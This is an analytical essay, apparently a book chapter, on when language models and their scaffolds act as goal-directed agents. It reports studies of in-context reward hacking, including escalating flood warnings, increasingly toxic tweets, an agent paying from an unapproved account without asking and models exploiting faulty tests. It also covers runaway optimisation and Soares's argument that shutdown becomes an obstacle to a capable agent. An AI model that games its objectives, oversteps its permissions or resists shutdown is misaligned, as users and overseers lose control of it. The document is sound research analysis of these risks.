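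The argument that a predictor in a loop becomes an agent needs some adjustment. A pure predictor can be put in the loop, but it will be a worse agent than its knowledge would suggest, because it misjudges what its actions show and what it will do next. Training on outcomes fixes this and may make the model better at pursuing goals in general, whichever goal the training rewards. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep these limits on purpose, by choosing training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could complete. This seems hard to sustain commercially, because the developer would have to forgo training on outcomes, which is how companies make agents good at the long tasks customers pay for.

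## A language model that revises its output in response to feedback

Training on outcomes changes a model's weights, but a loop can change what a model does without changing them. Pan's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes experiments from 2024 in which a language model repeatedly revised its work, improved on the measure it was working towards, and did harm along the way. Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, and "in-context" means it happens through the text the model reads, without any training.

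The definition of in-context reward hacking uses two quantities, the stated objective and a harmful side effect that nobody mentioned. A run shows optimization if the objective is higher at the end than at the start, and in-context reward hacking if the side effect is higher too. This is much weaker than requiring internal search or a high score on Yudkowsky's measure. A number that changes at random ends up higher about half the time, so the rise has to be consistent across many runs to count as evidence of optimization.

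### Output refinement

In output refinement, the model improves a text it wrote earlier. In the simplest experiment, GPT-4 wrote something with a given quality, such as a memorable tagline or a sincere apology. The scaffold then returned the text with a prompt for a version with more of that quality, for 11 turns. The experiment covered 20 kinds of text on four topics each. Three language models compared the versions in pairs, and all three tended to rate later ones higher.

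One task began with an urgent flood warning that announced severe flash floods and a mandatory evacuation. By the eighth rewrite, the warning included the phrases "GLOBAL EXTINCTION" and "the final traces of humanity". This version was more urgent, but no emergency service would send it. Each prompt asked for more urgency than the last, so no version could be urgent enough, whereas a thermostat stops heating at a set temperature.

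The scaffold always passed on the latest version, whether it was better or worse, so this isn't selection. It is hardly control either, because the model had written everything it got back.

The next experiment added GPT-3.5 as a judge. GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news headlines in the style of four American news outlets. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 picked the more engaging of the old and new tweets, and GPT-4 started the next rewrite from that one. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging and, according to two separate classifiers, more toxic. The first version of one tweet about the French president's pension reform asked whether it was "a necessary step towards fiscal health", and the last version included the hashtag #MacronDictatorship.

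This is selection, with two candidates per round. On a live account it would be a mixture of selection and control, because readers would have to see both tweets before anyone could count the responses.

Selection can raise toxicity even though nothing in the loop measures it. Suppose each rewrite changes engagement by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one unit. Keeping the more engaging version then raises engagement by an average of 0.4 units per round. If changes in toxicity have the same distribution and a correlation of 0.3 with changes in engagement, toxicity rises by an average of 0.12 units per round, or 1.2 after ten rounds. This can happen even if the model doesn't predict that anger attracts readers, as long as its angrier drafts are kept slightly more often.

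The result has some weaknesses. No person read the tweets, and GPT-3.5 both chose the winners and supplied the engagement scores, so some rise in engagement was close to guaranteed. Average toxicity stayed at about 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions of the outlets given to GPT-4 were also far from neutral, and the one for Breitbart described it as posting racist tweets. But a fixed description can't easily explain why toxicity rose from one round to the next, and toxicity also rose when the model imitated NPR, a fairly neutral broadcaster.

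In the NPR run, which used the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3, the effect was stronger in the larger models. Pan suggests that larger models follow instructions better, and so are more likely to exploit an instruction that leaves something out. Asking GPT-4 for a more engaging tweet "that is not toxic" weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared when four agents competed, each starting from the tweet that had won the previous round.

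### Policy refinement

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In policy refinement, feedback changes those probabilities. In Pan's example, an agent with an invoice to pay starts with a 99% chance of trying to send the money. After an error message about an insufficient balance, it has an 80% chance of trying to add funds. Only the text has changed, not the bank account or the model's weights.

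The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which GPT-4 simulates the tools. Some tool calls failed, up to three times per task. The agents were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with two prompts, one of which asked for safe behaviour.

In one run, a user wanted to sell five bitcoins quickly, below the market price of about $45,000. The agent offered them at 5% below and got an error because the price was too low. It tried 2%, then 1%, then roughly half a percent, which went through. This is control, because the agent adjusted its offer after each error and never compared the four offers.

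Pan reports that the agents' total helpfulness increased with more rounds of errors, but this total can't fall as the number of errors goes up. The total for two errors, for example, adds up the scores of all tasks with two errors or fewer, and no score is negative. The result does show that agents complete some tasks despite errors.

The evidence of harm is better. In runs with exactly three errors, GPT-4 gave the worst violation of the user's constraints in each stretch between errors a score from 0 to 3. For all four agents, violations tended to become more severe as the run went on. That might be partly because the risky step in a task, such as a payment, usually comes near the end. But Pan also varied the chance that any tool call would fail from 10% to 70%, and GPT-3.5 committed more violations on the same tasks when errors were more common.

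One agent had to send $332 to John. The account it tried had too little money, and an attempt to add $1,000 failed. The agent then listed the user's accounts, found another one and paid from that without asking. Unlike the tweet loop, this agent at least partly found new means, although its tools made the other account easy to find.

| Loop | What comes back | Does the scaffold keep the better version? | Selection or control? |
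|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for more of a quality | The model's last version | No | Neither, just more computation |
| Tweets with a judge | The winner of two tweets | Yes | Selection, or a mixture on a live account |
| Four competing agents | The winner of four tweets | Yes | Selection |
| Recovering from errors | Error messages | No | Control |

### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the experiments on in-context reward hacking were Claude 3 and GPT-4. The dissertation cites later failures in two products, xAI's chatbot Grok (which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025) and OpenAI's Codex, as cases of harmful feedback loops, but these are incidents rather than controlled tests. No one seems to have published a rerun of the tweet or payment experiments on current models, so the evidence about those models comes from other set-ups.

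The closest study is *COBALT* (2026), which gave models programming problems and feedback from test cases, some of which were wrong. The models could edit their code but not the tests. Even the latest models showed considerable in-context reward hacking. Wrong tests are like a faulty thermometer, which takes a controller further from the right temperature the more closely the controller follows it.

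*CCTU* (2026) found that models often break constraints when they use tools, especially limits on the number of calls. It suggests that models learned to overlook these limits from training that rewards eventual success through trial and error. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.1 broke limits on particular tools less often but broke the limit on total calls more often. These findings resemble what Pan saw, but *CCTU* didn't test whether violations increase after errors. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, without training on the task, score high on the reward they can observe and worse on hidden safety objectives, but these models weren't revising their output in a loop.

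A partial remedy is to have the model revise its instructions. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws planted in their instructions 50–70% of the time. When the models revised those instructions, that rate typically fell by more than 90%.

The general weakness therefore persists in recent models. How badly a current model would do at Pan's own tasks is unknown.

### Language models as thermostats

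Pan's tweet loop asked for as much engagement as possible, so it is no great surprise that the model overshot. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models a quantity to hold steady instead. At each step the model reads a level and decides how much to add:

new level = level + amount added + random change

The random change is a whole number from −5 to 3, so the level falls by one per step on average. The target is 100. The model earns a point for every unit it adds. At every step where the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of the difference. The model cannot lower the level and can only wait for it to fall. A one-line rule that adds the shortfall when the level is below 100, and nothing otherwise, is enough to do well.

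The experiment tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps each, with the full history in every prompt. Both models mostly succeeded. But when each had to regulate two levels at the same time, A and B, neither of which affected the other, both models sometimes drove one level far beyond its target.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini regulated well for 41 steps, then kept adding to B, which finished 227 above target. In another, it added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 to B in successive steps and, with some interruptions, increased the amount to 325 by step 99, when B was nearly 11,000 above target. That step earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of more than 100,000. The prompts listed gains and penalties separately throughout.

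Meanwhile, the model kept A within 10 of its target in every step the paper prints. When A fell six below target at step 99, the model added exactly six. So in a single run, the model regulated A but not B. Feedback about B had almost stopped affecting what the model did, so the runaway wasn't caused by too strong a response to feedback.

In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two stores, which started at 110 and 120 units. Each extra unit in a store was worth less than the one before, and imbalance between the stores brought a penalty. In one trial, Haiku put all ten units into the same store from step 11 to the end. On the last step, by the paper's formulas, this earned about 0.9 points and brought a penalty of 460 points. An explicit hint about balance helped, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still moved from a 5 and 5 split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and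 so on to 0 and 10, where it stayed.

The last task was to harvest a resource that grows back. GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle, even when the stock was at its maximum of 20. It could have taken 5 at every step without running the stock down. Haiku tended to take too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give failure rates. They read the logs by hand and picked examples to illustrate kinds of failure, and they say some trials went well from start to finish. A post about the same work, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, adds that models usually don't recover once they flip. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes a successor that would test remedies. The work shows that a language model can fail in this way, but without failure rates or tests of newer models, it doesn't show how often today's models do.

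They compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, which seems to credit the model with too much. It fails Yudkowsky's test for having preferences, because "it adds five more than last time" is a short description of what it does. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on maximizing when unsure, because reinforcement learning usually assumes that more is better. Another is that models start to continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The printed sequences support the second hypothesis, since a text predictor would be likely to continue a pattern like 15, 20, 25. But copying doesn't explain why the task with one level went well, since it builds up just as long a history.

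### Harm without a forecast

The flood warning became absurd because the model was repeatedly prompted for more. The tweets could become more toxic merely because harsher ones won more often, and level B could rise because the model copied its own output. None of these explanations requires a system that chooses actions for their predicted effects on the world. Harm from a loop is therefore not evidence of consequentialist agency. It isn't evidence against such agency either, because an agent that knew outrage attracts readers might well write the same tweets.

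The payment to John is harder to classify. Before paying, the agent wrote that it could send the money from the other account, which is a short forecast of what an action would achieve. Pan argues that general-purpose models infer why they received the feedback and revise their whole approach, whereas a specialized system would make a small local adjustment. The run fits that explanation, but it also fits a model trained on text about many people paying from another account when the first one was short.

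One could tell the two apart by changing the consequences without changing the feedback so far. Suppose the prompt for the tweet loop mentions that the platform will suspend abusive accounts at the end of the month. An agent that chooses by predicted effects, and needs the account, would soften its tweets at once, while a loop that only keeps whichever tweet drew more attention would continue as before until the suspension. If the model softened its drafts, this would be some evidence of forecasting inside the model, since the judge's preferences would not have changed.

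If the loop has no foresight, adding toxicity to the judge's score should largely fix it, provided the score measures toxicity well. But an agent with foresight might look for another way to get attention that the new score doesn't cover.

### Does tighter feedback breed agency?

Some researchers think that feedback tends to produce agency in a system that predicts. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science. The theory holds that a creature can reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses either by correcting its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can change the expectation or put on a coat.

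According to *Predictive Minds*, language models already fit this theory, except that they have no tight loop that lets them perceive their effects on the world. They do have effects, because people read and use what they write. The paper gives reasons to think the loop may soon close, and suggests that models might then become more self-aware and acquire a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

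This loop runs through training, whereas Pan's runs through the prompt. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit said the path from a model's actions back to its learning isn't really closed, or at least isn't fast. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* says this is because training happens only occasionally and models run on old data. A coding agent now gets the result of a command within seconds, but its weights don't change during the run, so such scaffolds don't test the claim.

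The prediction about self-models is plausible, because a model whose own output keeps appearing in its training data can predict that data better by predicting itself. The padlock experiment of Douglas and colleagues supports this on a tiny scale, since retraining the predictor on its own games largely removed its overconfidence. But the goal in those games came from the surrounding program, which conditioned the model on success.

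There is less reason to expect the model to have a drive to change the world. Ordinary training compares each prediction with text that already exists, and does not reward the model for having made that text easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design depends on training staying this way. Reinforcement learning does reward the model for what happens after it acts, but that reward is then enough to explain any goal-seeking, without appealing to prediction error.

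The case for this view is still mostly theoretical. Thermostats get immediate feedback but never develop a model of themselves, so feedback could have this effect only in a system that also learns. One could test the view directly by training two copies of a model, only one of which regularly learned from the results of its own actions, and checking whether that copy became better at predicting itself and began to steer towards situations it could predict.

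## An agent that predicts the results of several actions before choosing

A chess engine is a controller with a search inside it. It plays each game once and can't take a move back, so playing is control. Choosing a move is selection, because the engine tries out a huge number of continuations on a board in memory, where a bad line wastes only computing time. If every position allows about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means searching about 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play.

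The engine also needs to predict its opponent. Suppose taking a pawn is worth +3 if the opponent misses the best reply and −5 if the opponent finds it, while a quiet move is worth +1 or 0, depending on the reply. The usual method assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the engine, so the capture scores −5, the quiet move scores 0, and the engine plays the quiet move. After the opponent replies, whether as predicted or not, the engine searches again from the new position.

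The same engine can be judged as a selector, by whether it finds moves that rank high by its own evaluation, or as a controller, by whether it wins. *Selection vs Control* likens this to the difference between a map and the territory, because the search happens in a model of the world and the results happen in the world. In chess the map is nearly perfect, since the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, and the main guesswork is in valuing the positions where the search stops. The route planner with a badly wrong map is at the other extreme, because it selects well by its map but controls badly in the world.

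### Model predictive control

Engineers have long run chemical plants in much the same way, and they call the method model predictive control:

1. Propose several actions, or short sequences of actions.
2. Predict what would follow from each over the next few steps (the horizon).
3. Score the predicted results.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what happened and start again.

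The thermostat that compared eight heating schedules becomes a model predictive controller if it carries out only the first step of the best schedule and then compares all eight again. It discards the remaining steps because, by the next step, it has an observation where it previously had only a prediction, so a new plan should be better than the rest of the old one.

A longer horizon lets an agent predict delayed consequences. A chess engine that looks only one move ahead will take a defended pawn with its queen, because it doesn't predict that the queen will be captured on the next move. But a longer horizon also takes more computation, and later predictions depend on earlier ones.

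A language model can propose the actions, predict their results and score them, with a different prompt for each job. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, calls this the propose–simulate–score pattern. It is a literal implementation of the outer-program route to goal-directed behaviour, in which ordinary code ranks a predictor's forecasts, acts on the best one and feeds back the result. Premise 2 of the argument about looped predictors therefore describes software that already exists.

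### From coloured blocks to websites

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, RAP ("Reasoning via Planning"), which planned entirely using a language model's predictions. One of its tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into given stacks. RAP's code listed the legal moves, and the language model, LLaMA-33B, predicted the arrangement after each one. RAP scored each move by combining the probability the model assigned to it with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement met.

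RAP explores these moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most promising sequences a little at a time. From each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N ÷ n)

where Q is the estimated future reward of the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and w sets the weight given to neglected moves. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a position 20 times. A move with an estimate of 0.6 and 16 tries gets 1.03, while a move with an estimate of 0.5 and 4 tries gets 1.37. The search tries the second move next, although it looks worse so far.

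When the model reasoned step by step without search, it solved 17% of the two-step puzzles, 2% of the four-step puzzles and none of the six-step puzzles. RAP, with 20 rounds of search, solved 100%, 88% and 42%. Extra attempts can't explain this, because the plain model solved only 23%, 7% and 0% even when it had ten attempts at each puzzle and needed just one to succeed. Part of the gain came from the scaffold, however, since RAP chose from a list of legal moves and the plain model had to work out which moves were legal. On school mathematics the gain from search was small. Ten rounds of RAP answered 48.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten ordinary answers.

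RAP performs only selection, because it returns a complete plan without moving a block. If the model misplaces a block in its first prediction, no feedback from the world corrects the error. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that RAP uses the same model to generate steps and to reward them, so one false belief can lead the model both to propose a bad step and to reward it.

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), also from 2023, brought tree search to agents that use tools. It carries out actions, observes the real results and returns to an earlier state when a branch goes badly. In Demski's terms, it searches the territory rather than the map. This avoids prediction errors but requires an environment where actions can be undone.

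Most websites give an agent no simple way to undo its actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amazon, where an agent can't simply reverse placing an order or creating an account. The paper's agent, WebDreamer, therefore predicts the results of several actions before carrying one out. GPT-4o proposes actions, discards the irrelevant ones and describes how each of the others would change the page. It then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The scaffold averages several ratings for each action, carries out the one with the highest average and repeats the process with the real new page.

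On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that researchers can reset, the plain loop completed 17.6% of tasks, WebDreamer 23.6%, and a tree search that carried out candidate actions instead of predicting their results 26.2%. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the plain loop, and the tree search took 9 to 12 times as long. On live websites, where the tree search wasn't feasible, WebDreamer raised success from 26.0% to 37.0% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another set of 104. The second gain is five tasks, so it could easily be luck, but WebDreamer did better than the plain loop on all three sets of tasks.

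WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model began to simulate clicks on things that weren't on the page it had predicted. Every simulated path then seemed to lead somewhere useful, so the scorer had little basis for choosing between them. A chess engine doesn't have this problem, because its rules exclude illegal moves at any depth.

### Whether the predictions do the work

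Later work mostly tried to improve the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes two agents from 2025: WMA, whose world model predicts only what an action changes, and SimuRA, which compares broader actions using written summaries of the situation. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains a separate world model on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, and lets the agent vary how far ahead it looks. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) borrows a form of predictive control that weights many candidates by their predicted results.

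These designs assume that an agent benefits from predicting what its actions will do. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested that assumption in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step, the model proposed up to four different actions and scored them, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The agents differed only in the note that the model read beside each action. The table gives the share of 134 games that each agent won.

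| Note beside each action | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison: the plain loop | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| No note | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| The model's own prediction | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| The true result of the action | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Look-ahead helped Qwen a great deal but did not help Gemma. For Gemma, scoring the actions without predictions gave worse results than taking the first action the model proposed, and adding predictions only made up the loss. With both models, each step needed eight samples to produce the candidates, then up to four predictions and four scores, for a total of up to 16 outputs, compared with one in the plain loop.

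For Qwen, predictions worked about as well as the truth, even though they were mostly false. When the agent went somewhere because it had predicted the object it needed would be there, the object was missing two times in three. A note that only repeated an earlier observation produced two thirds of the benefit. Swapping the predictions between actions cut success to 76.1%, so their content mattered. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly bring together what the model already knows about each option, which it would otherwise have to find in a long history. For example, the agent returned less often to places it had already searched.

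Their other experiment supports this. They took 1,590 single decisions from the game and worked out the best action for each. True observations made the models' choices 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate, but the models' own predictions changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. The most important fact about an action was usually whether the agent could perform it. When the agent couldn't, a model without that information predicted success, and a model with it had usually rated the action lower already.

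An earlier test by Gu and colleagues seems to contradict this finding, because WebDreamer lost most of its gain when they removed the simulation. But that also removed the description of each action, so the test can't show whether the gain came from foresight or from the description serving as a helpful reminder. Chen and Chen do separate the two, though only in a single game, with models of modest size and one-step predictions. Larger models may well foresee more. Still, code can rank actions by their predicted effects even if the predictions contain little foresight, so the second of the four questions is harder to answer than it looked.

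### When the best-looking plan is a mistake

Comparing forecasts creates another problem, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose an agent considers ten plans, each with a true value of 0.5. Its forecasts are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the plan with the highest forecast. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen plan's forecast averages about 0.65, but its true value is still 0.5.

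| Plans compared | Average forecast for the chosen plan | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

In this case, comparing more plans makes the agent more confident but no more successful. If the plans' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, half of the apparent gain is real, as with ordinary noise in best-of-n. The plan chosen from ten then has an average forecast of 0.72 and an average true value of 0.61.

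Search can do worse than choosing at random when the forecasts are least reliable for the worst plans. Suppose an agent has ten familiar plans, each worth 0.5 and forecast with the same small errors, and ten strange plans that are worth nothing and have errors five times as large. A random choice picks a worthless plan half the time. Choosing the plan with the highest forecast picks a worthless one 63% of the time, and more than 99% of the time if there are a hundred plans of each kind. This combination is plausible because strange plans are also the ones that appear least in a model's training data.

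In a small example from Chen and Chen, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. Taking the CD was the best action and scored 7.34 out of 9. Going to the bin was useless because the model was already there, but the model predicted that it would arrive and find the CD. This prediction raised the action's score from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the highest-scoring action. If the model had been given the true result, that nothing happens, the score would have been 5.04.

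The same effect appears on a larger scale in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret and the orders all take effect together. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained language models to predict the next board. Given every player's orders, their 8-billion-parameter model predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time. Given only one player's orders, it was correct 20.8% of the time, because it also had to predict what the other players would do.

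They then let an agent use a smaller model to predict the results of up to ten sets of orders and choose among them on that basis. When the model was given the other players' orders, having more options won the agent more territory. When it wasn't, having more options raised the predicted gain of the chosen option but not the agent's actual gain, as in the table above. A further test, in which Ni and colleagues changed a player's orders in ways that made no difference to the real next board, suggests why. Without the other players' orders, the trained models still predicted a difference in more than half of these cases. An agent that ranks its options by such differences is therefore ranking them partly by inconsistent guesses about its opponents.

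### What feedback can repair

Carrying out one action, observing the result and then planning again stops prediction errors from building on one another. In the Diplomacy study, Ni and colleagues had the larger model predict five steps in a row, given only one player's orders. They scored how well the predicted pieces matched the real ones, with 100 as a perfect match. The model scored 55.4 on the fifth step when it worked from its own earlier predictions, and 86.5 when it was given the real board before each prediction.

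Seeing the true board corrects the agent's view of the current position, but not the model that made the forecasts. In the example of the ten equal plans, suppose the agent can learn a plan's true value by starting it. It starts the plan with a forecast of 0.65 and finds that it is worth 0.5. The next best forecast is about 0.60, so it switches, and finds that this plan is also worth 0.5. On average five of the ten forecasts are too high, so the agent starts about five plans before no remaining forecast is above 0.5. It loses little if starting a plan is free, but if each start means hiring people or signing a lease, it could use up its budget on plans it then abandons. It can avoid some of this by learning from the first few plans that its high forecasts are generally too high.

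Some mistakes can't be undone. Attempting an impossible action in ALFWorld only wastes a step, but a wrong click on a shopping site can buy something. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake on 1% of its steps will make at least one in 87% of 200-step tasks, however carefully it observes the results. Feedback is also of little use if it arrives after the task is over, as it might for a medical treatment with slow side effects.

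Feedback also doesn't help when the score itself is wrong. If an agent's scorer counts any page that displays "order complete" as a success, then ordering the wrong item still produces the page the agent predicted, which confirms its forecast. And the agent never observes what the rejected plans would have done, so a good plan whose forecast is too low can stay ranked low indefinitely.

### Is the danger in the plan or in the agent?

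If an agent that acts on its own plans is risky, an obvious precaution is to separate planning from acting. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, could propose a plan, and people could read it and decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky has long argued that goal-directed reasoning is much harder to avoid than it appears, and he and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo debated the point in 2021. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which another researcher, John Wentworth, applies the idea to oracles. His example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans don't work. Most of those that do involve acquiring resources and power, since these help with almost anything hard. And most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a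 plan can satisfy "cure cancer" while ignoring nearly all of them. The argument doesn't assume an agent, because for Wentworth the danger comes from the difficulty of the search. It is therefore there whether a machine or people carry out the plan.

People could inspect the plans and reject the unsafe ones, but how well this works depends on how common unsafe plans are. Suppose inspectors approve every safe plan and miss 1% of the unsafe ones. If half of an oracle's plans are safe, then 99% of the approved plans are safe. If only one plan in a thousand is safe, inspectors approve about ten unsafe plans for every safe one, so only 9% of the approved plans are safe.

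The outcome therefore depends a good deal on where the plans come from. Wentworth's list contains every possible plan, whereas a language model proposes plans that resemble things people have written, and most people who write about curing cancer don't propose seizing a government first. Picking the best of ten proposals, as in best-of-n, makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as it would be without selection. But a look-ahead agent picks again at every step, so over 20 steps the limit for a whole sequence of actions rises to a factor of 10²⁰, if the scorer favours the sequence's next action each time. The agent can therefore take a course of action that its predictor would almost never have written as a single plan, while the people watching it see only one ordinary-looking step at a time.

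In a comment on the post, Ngo objects that the argument proves too much. Its wording fits equally well if "cure cancer" is replaced with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, or even taking over the galaxy. Yet the argument is plainly false for chess, since engines beat grandmasters without seeking power over anyone. Ngo guesses that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but would grant that it holds for taking over the galaxy. The argument gives no reason to group curing cancer with taking over the galaxy rather than with the tasks for which it fails.

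Ngo accepts that a highly agentic system would do most of these tasks better. The disagreement is about whether the *first* system able to do a given task has to be highly agentic. People find it hard to separate being able to do a task from being highly agentic, but evolution shaped people much more for surviving and competing than for research, so machines might excel at science while remaining poor at taking power.

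Several commenters answer that the difference is how broad the domain is. Chess is hard, but the engine acts only on a board, and its programmers can list everything it can do. Mathematics is similarly self-contained. A company or a cancer treatment depends on people, money and materials, and nobody can list in advance every action that might matter. One commenter illustrates this by giving the chess task to an oracle that knows about the world outside the board. The plan most likely to win might begin with asking the grandmaster how the trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the oracle knows about an affair and deliberately loses.

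Breadth seems to be the right answer, and it explains why chess is safe better than the game's difficulty does. But it doesn't settle the argument. Ngo asked why danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty and entanglement with the world rather than at half or twice that level, and nobody in the discussion offered a way to calculate the threshold. Breadth also depends on how a system is built, not only on its task. A program that searches a database of molecules for ones that bind to a tumour protein is working on cancer, but its domain is almost as narrow as chess.

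Another reply questions whether an oracle can remain only an oracle. No system can write out a winning chess game beforehand, because the right moves depend on the opponent's. A full plan would need an answer to every possible sequence of replies. With 30 possible replies to each move, it would need about 10⁵⁹ entries for the fortieth move alone. A player who observes the board after each reply needs to make only 40 decisions. According to this commenter, an oracle asked to plan for something comparably unpredictable can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, recommend building another system that reasons as events unfold, or request a new observation before every step. In the last case, it has become a model predictive controller whose chosen actions are carried out by people.

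Other commenters thought that a plan fixed in advance might solve some hard problems. They disagreed, for example, about how far a beginner could get with a perfect book of chess principles. The original commenter allowed that enormous amounts of fast trial and error might cure cancer. When such methods are enough, the oracle and the agent remain separate and inspection might work. But people who want results in situations that keep changing unexpectedly will find it quicker to let the system see what happened and choose the next step, and then to stop checking each step.

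### Doing without the search

The whole debate treats search as the sign of a powerful planner. To a control engineer this can look backwards, since search is what one falls back on when nobody has worked out the right rule. Take the room from the thermostat example, and suppose the heater can run at any power. The temperature at the end of the step will be exactly 20 °C if the heater adds

20 − T + 0.1 × (T − outside temperature)

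degrees, as long as that is within its range. With the room at 18 °C and 5 °C outside, the answer is 3.3 degrees. A program that tried a hundred settings on a simulated room would arrive at roughly the same figure with far more work.

One argument for search is that it does best with a very good model. In chess, for example, the rules are completely known, but nobody has a formula for the best move. A direct rule beats a search when the mathematics is tractable, but a search can still use a good model when it isn't.

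A plan is no less dangerous when a system produces it without search because, as Demski argued about learned control, equally effective systems have the same consequences. But a formula works only for the problem somebody derived it for, and nobody has derived one for running a company or curing a disease. For tasks that broad, builders can either use search or train a network until its first proposal is about as good as the best one a search would find. The trained network takes less compute to run, but it leaves no list of rejected alternatives for an inspector to read.

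## An agent that works round obstacles on long tasks

Suppose the hotel with the faulty booking software asks an agent to move ten years of reservations to a new database. During the night the disk fills up, so the agent compresses some old files. A conversion program no longer runs, so the agent writes its own. Some records use an undocumented date format, which the agent works out from the guests' invoices. By morning the agent has moved the reservations, using steps that nobody had planned.

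The fourth question is whether a system finds another way when its usual one fails. This agent does, unlike the thermostat, the missile and the robot arm. According to one argument, a system that can do this on long tasks already wants things, whatever goes on inside it.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this argument in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people were then reassured that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and argued that the two facts were more or less the same.

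For Soares, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A blender doesn't want to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about its wiring. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

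1. A long task in a large and surprising world runs into obstacles that nobody could list beforehand.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to return to the same target after each obstacle.
3. Returning to the same target whatever gets in the way is wanting, in the behaviourist sense.
4. The target need not be the one that developers trained for or that users asked for.
5. For such a system, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

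The arithmetic of irreversible mistakes supports step 2. For an agent to have a 90% chance of still being on target after 200 obstacles, its chance of permanently losing the target at each obstacle can be no more than about 1 in 1,900.

Step 4 is less well supported, as Soares admits. The main argument for it is an analogy with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants. People came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go together with having descendants. The invention of birth control made it clear that people had never been aiming to have descendants.

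Soares's whole argument is about control. Soares does say that it is hard to imagine such a planner without fairly strong optimization inside it, but none of the five steps depends on that or on any other claim about the system's internal states. By his definition, even an enormous table with an entry for every obstacle would count as wanting things. The definition is close to Flint's, in which an optimizing system keeps heading for its target after a disturbance, but Soares requires the system to handle a much wider variety of disturbances than a thermostat can. The argument needs a yes to two of the four questions, the ones about feedback and new means. It leaves open whether the system compares candidates or scores them by their predicted effects.

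### Where the agent begins and ends

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that language-model agents already return to their target after obstacles, and that nobody disputes this. But a system that is good at answering "which action would produce the most X?" need not want X, since it will answer just as well if someone asks about Y instead. The risk depends on whether the system keeps pushing towards the same thing whichever question it gets. Christiano can therefore accept Soares's definition of wanting in step 3 and still deny that resistance to shutdown follows from it.

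One commenter, trying to make the case for Soares's side, answered that whether the system wants anything depends on what we count as part of it. The model alone turns questions into answers and has no target, but the model and its scaffold together may want things in a worrying way, even if no one ever trained a network to have goals.

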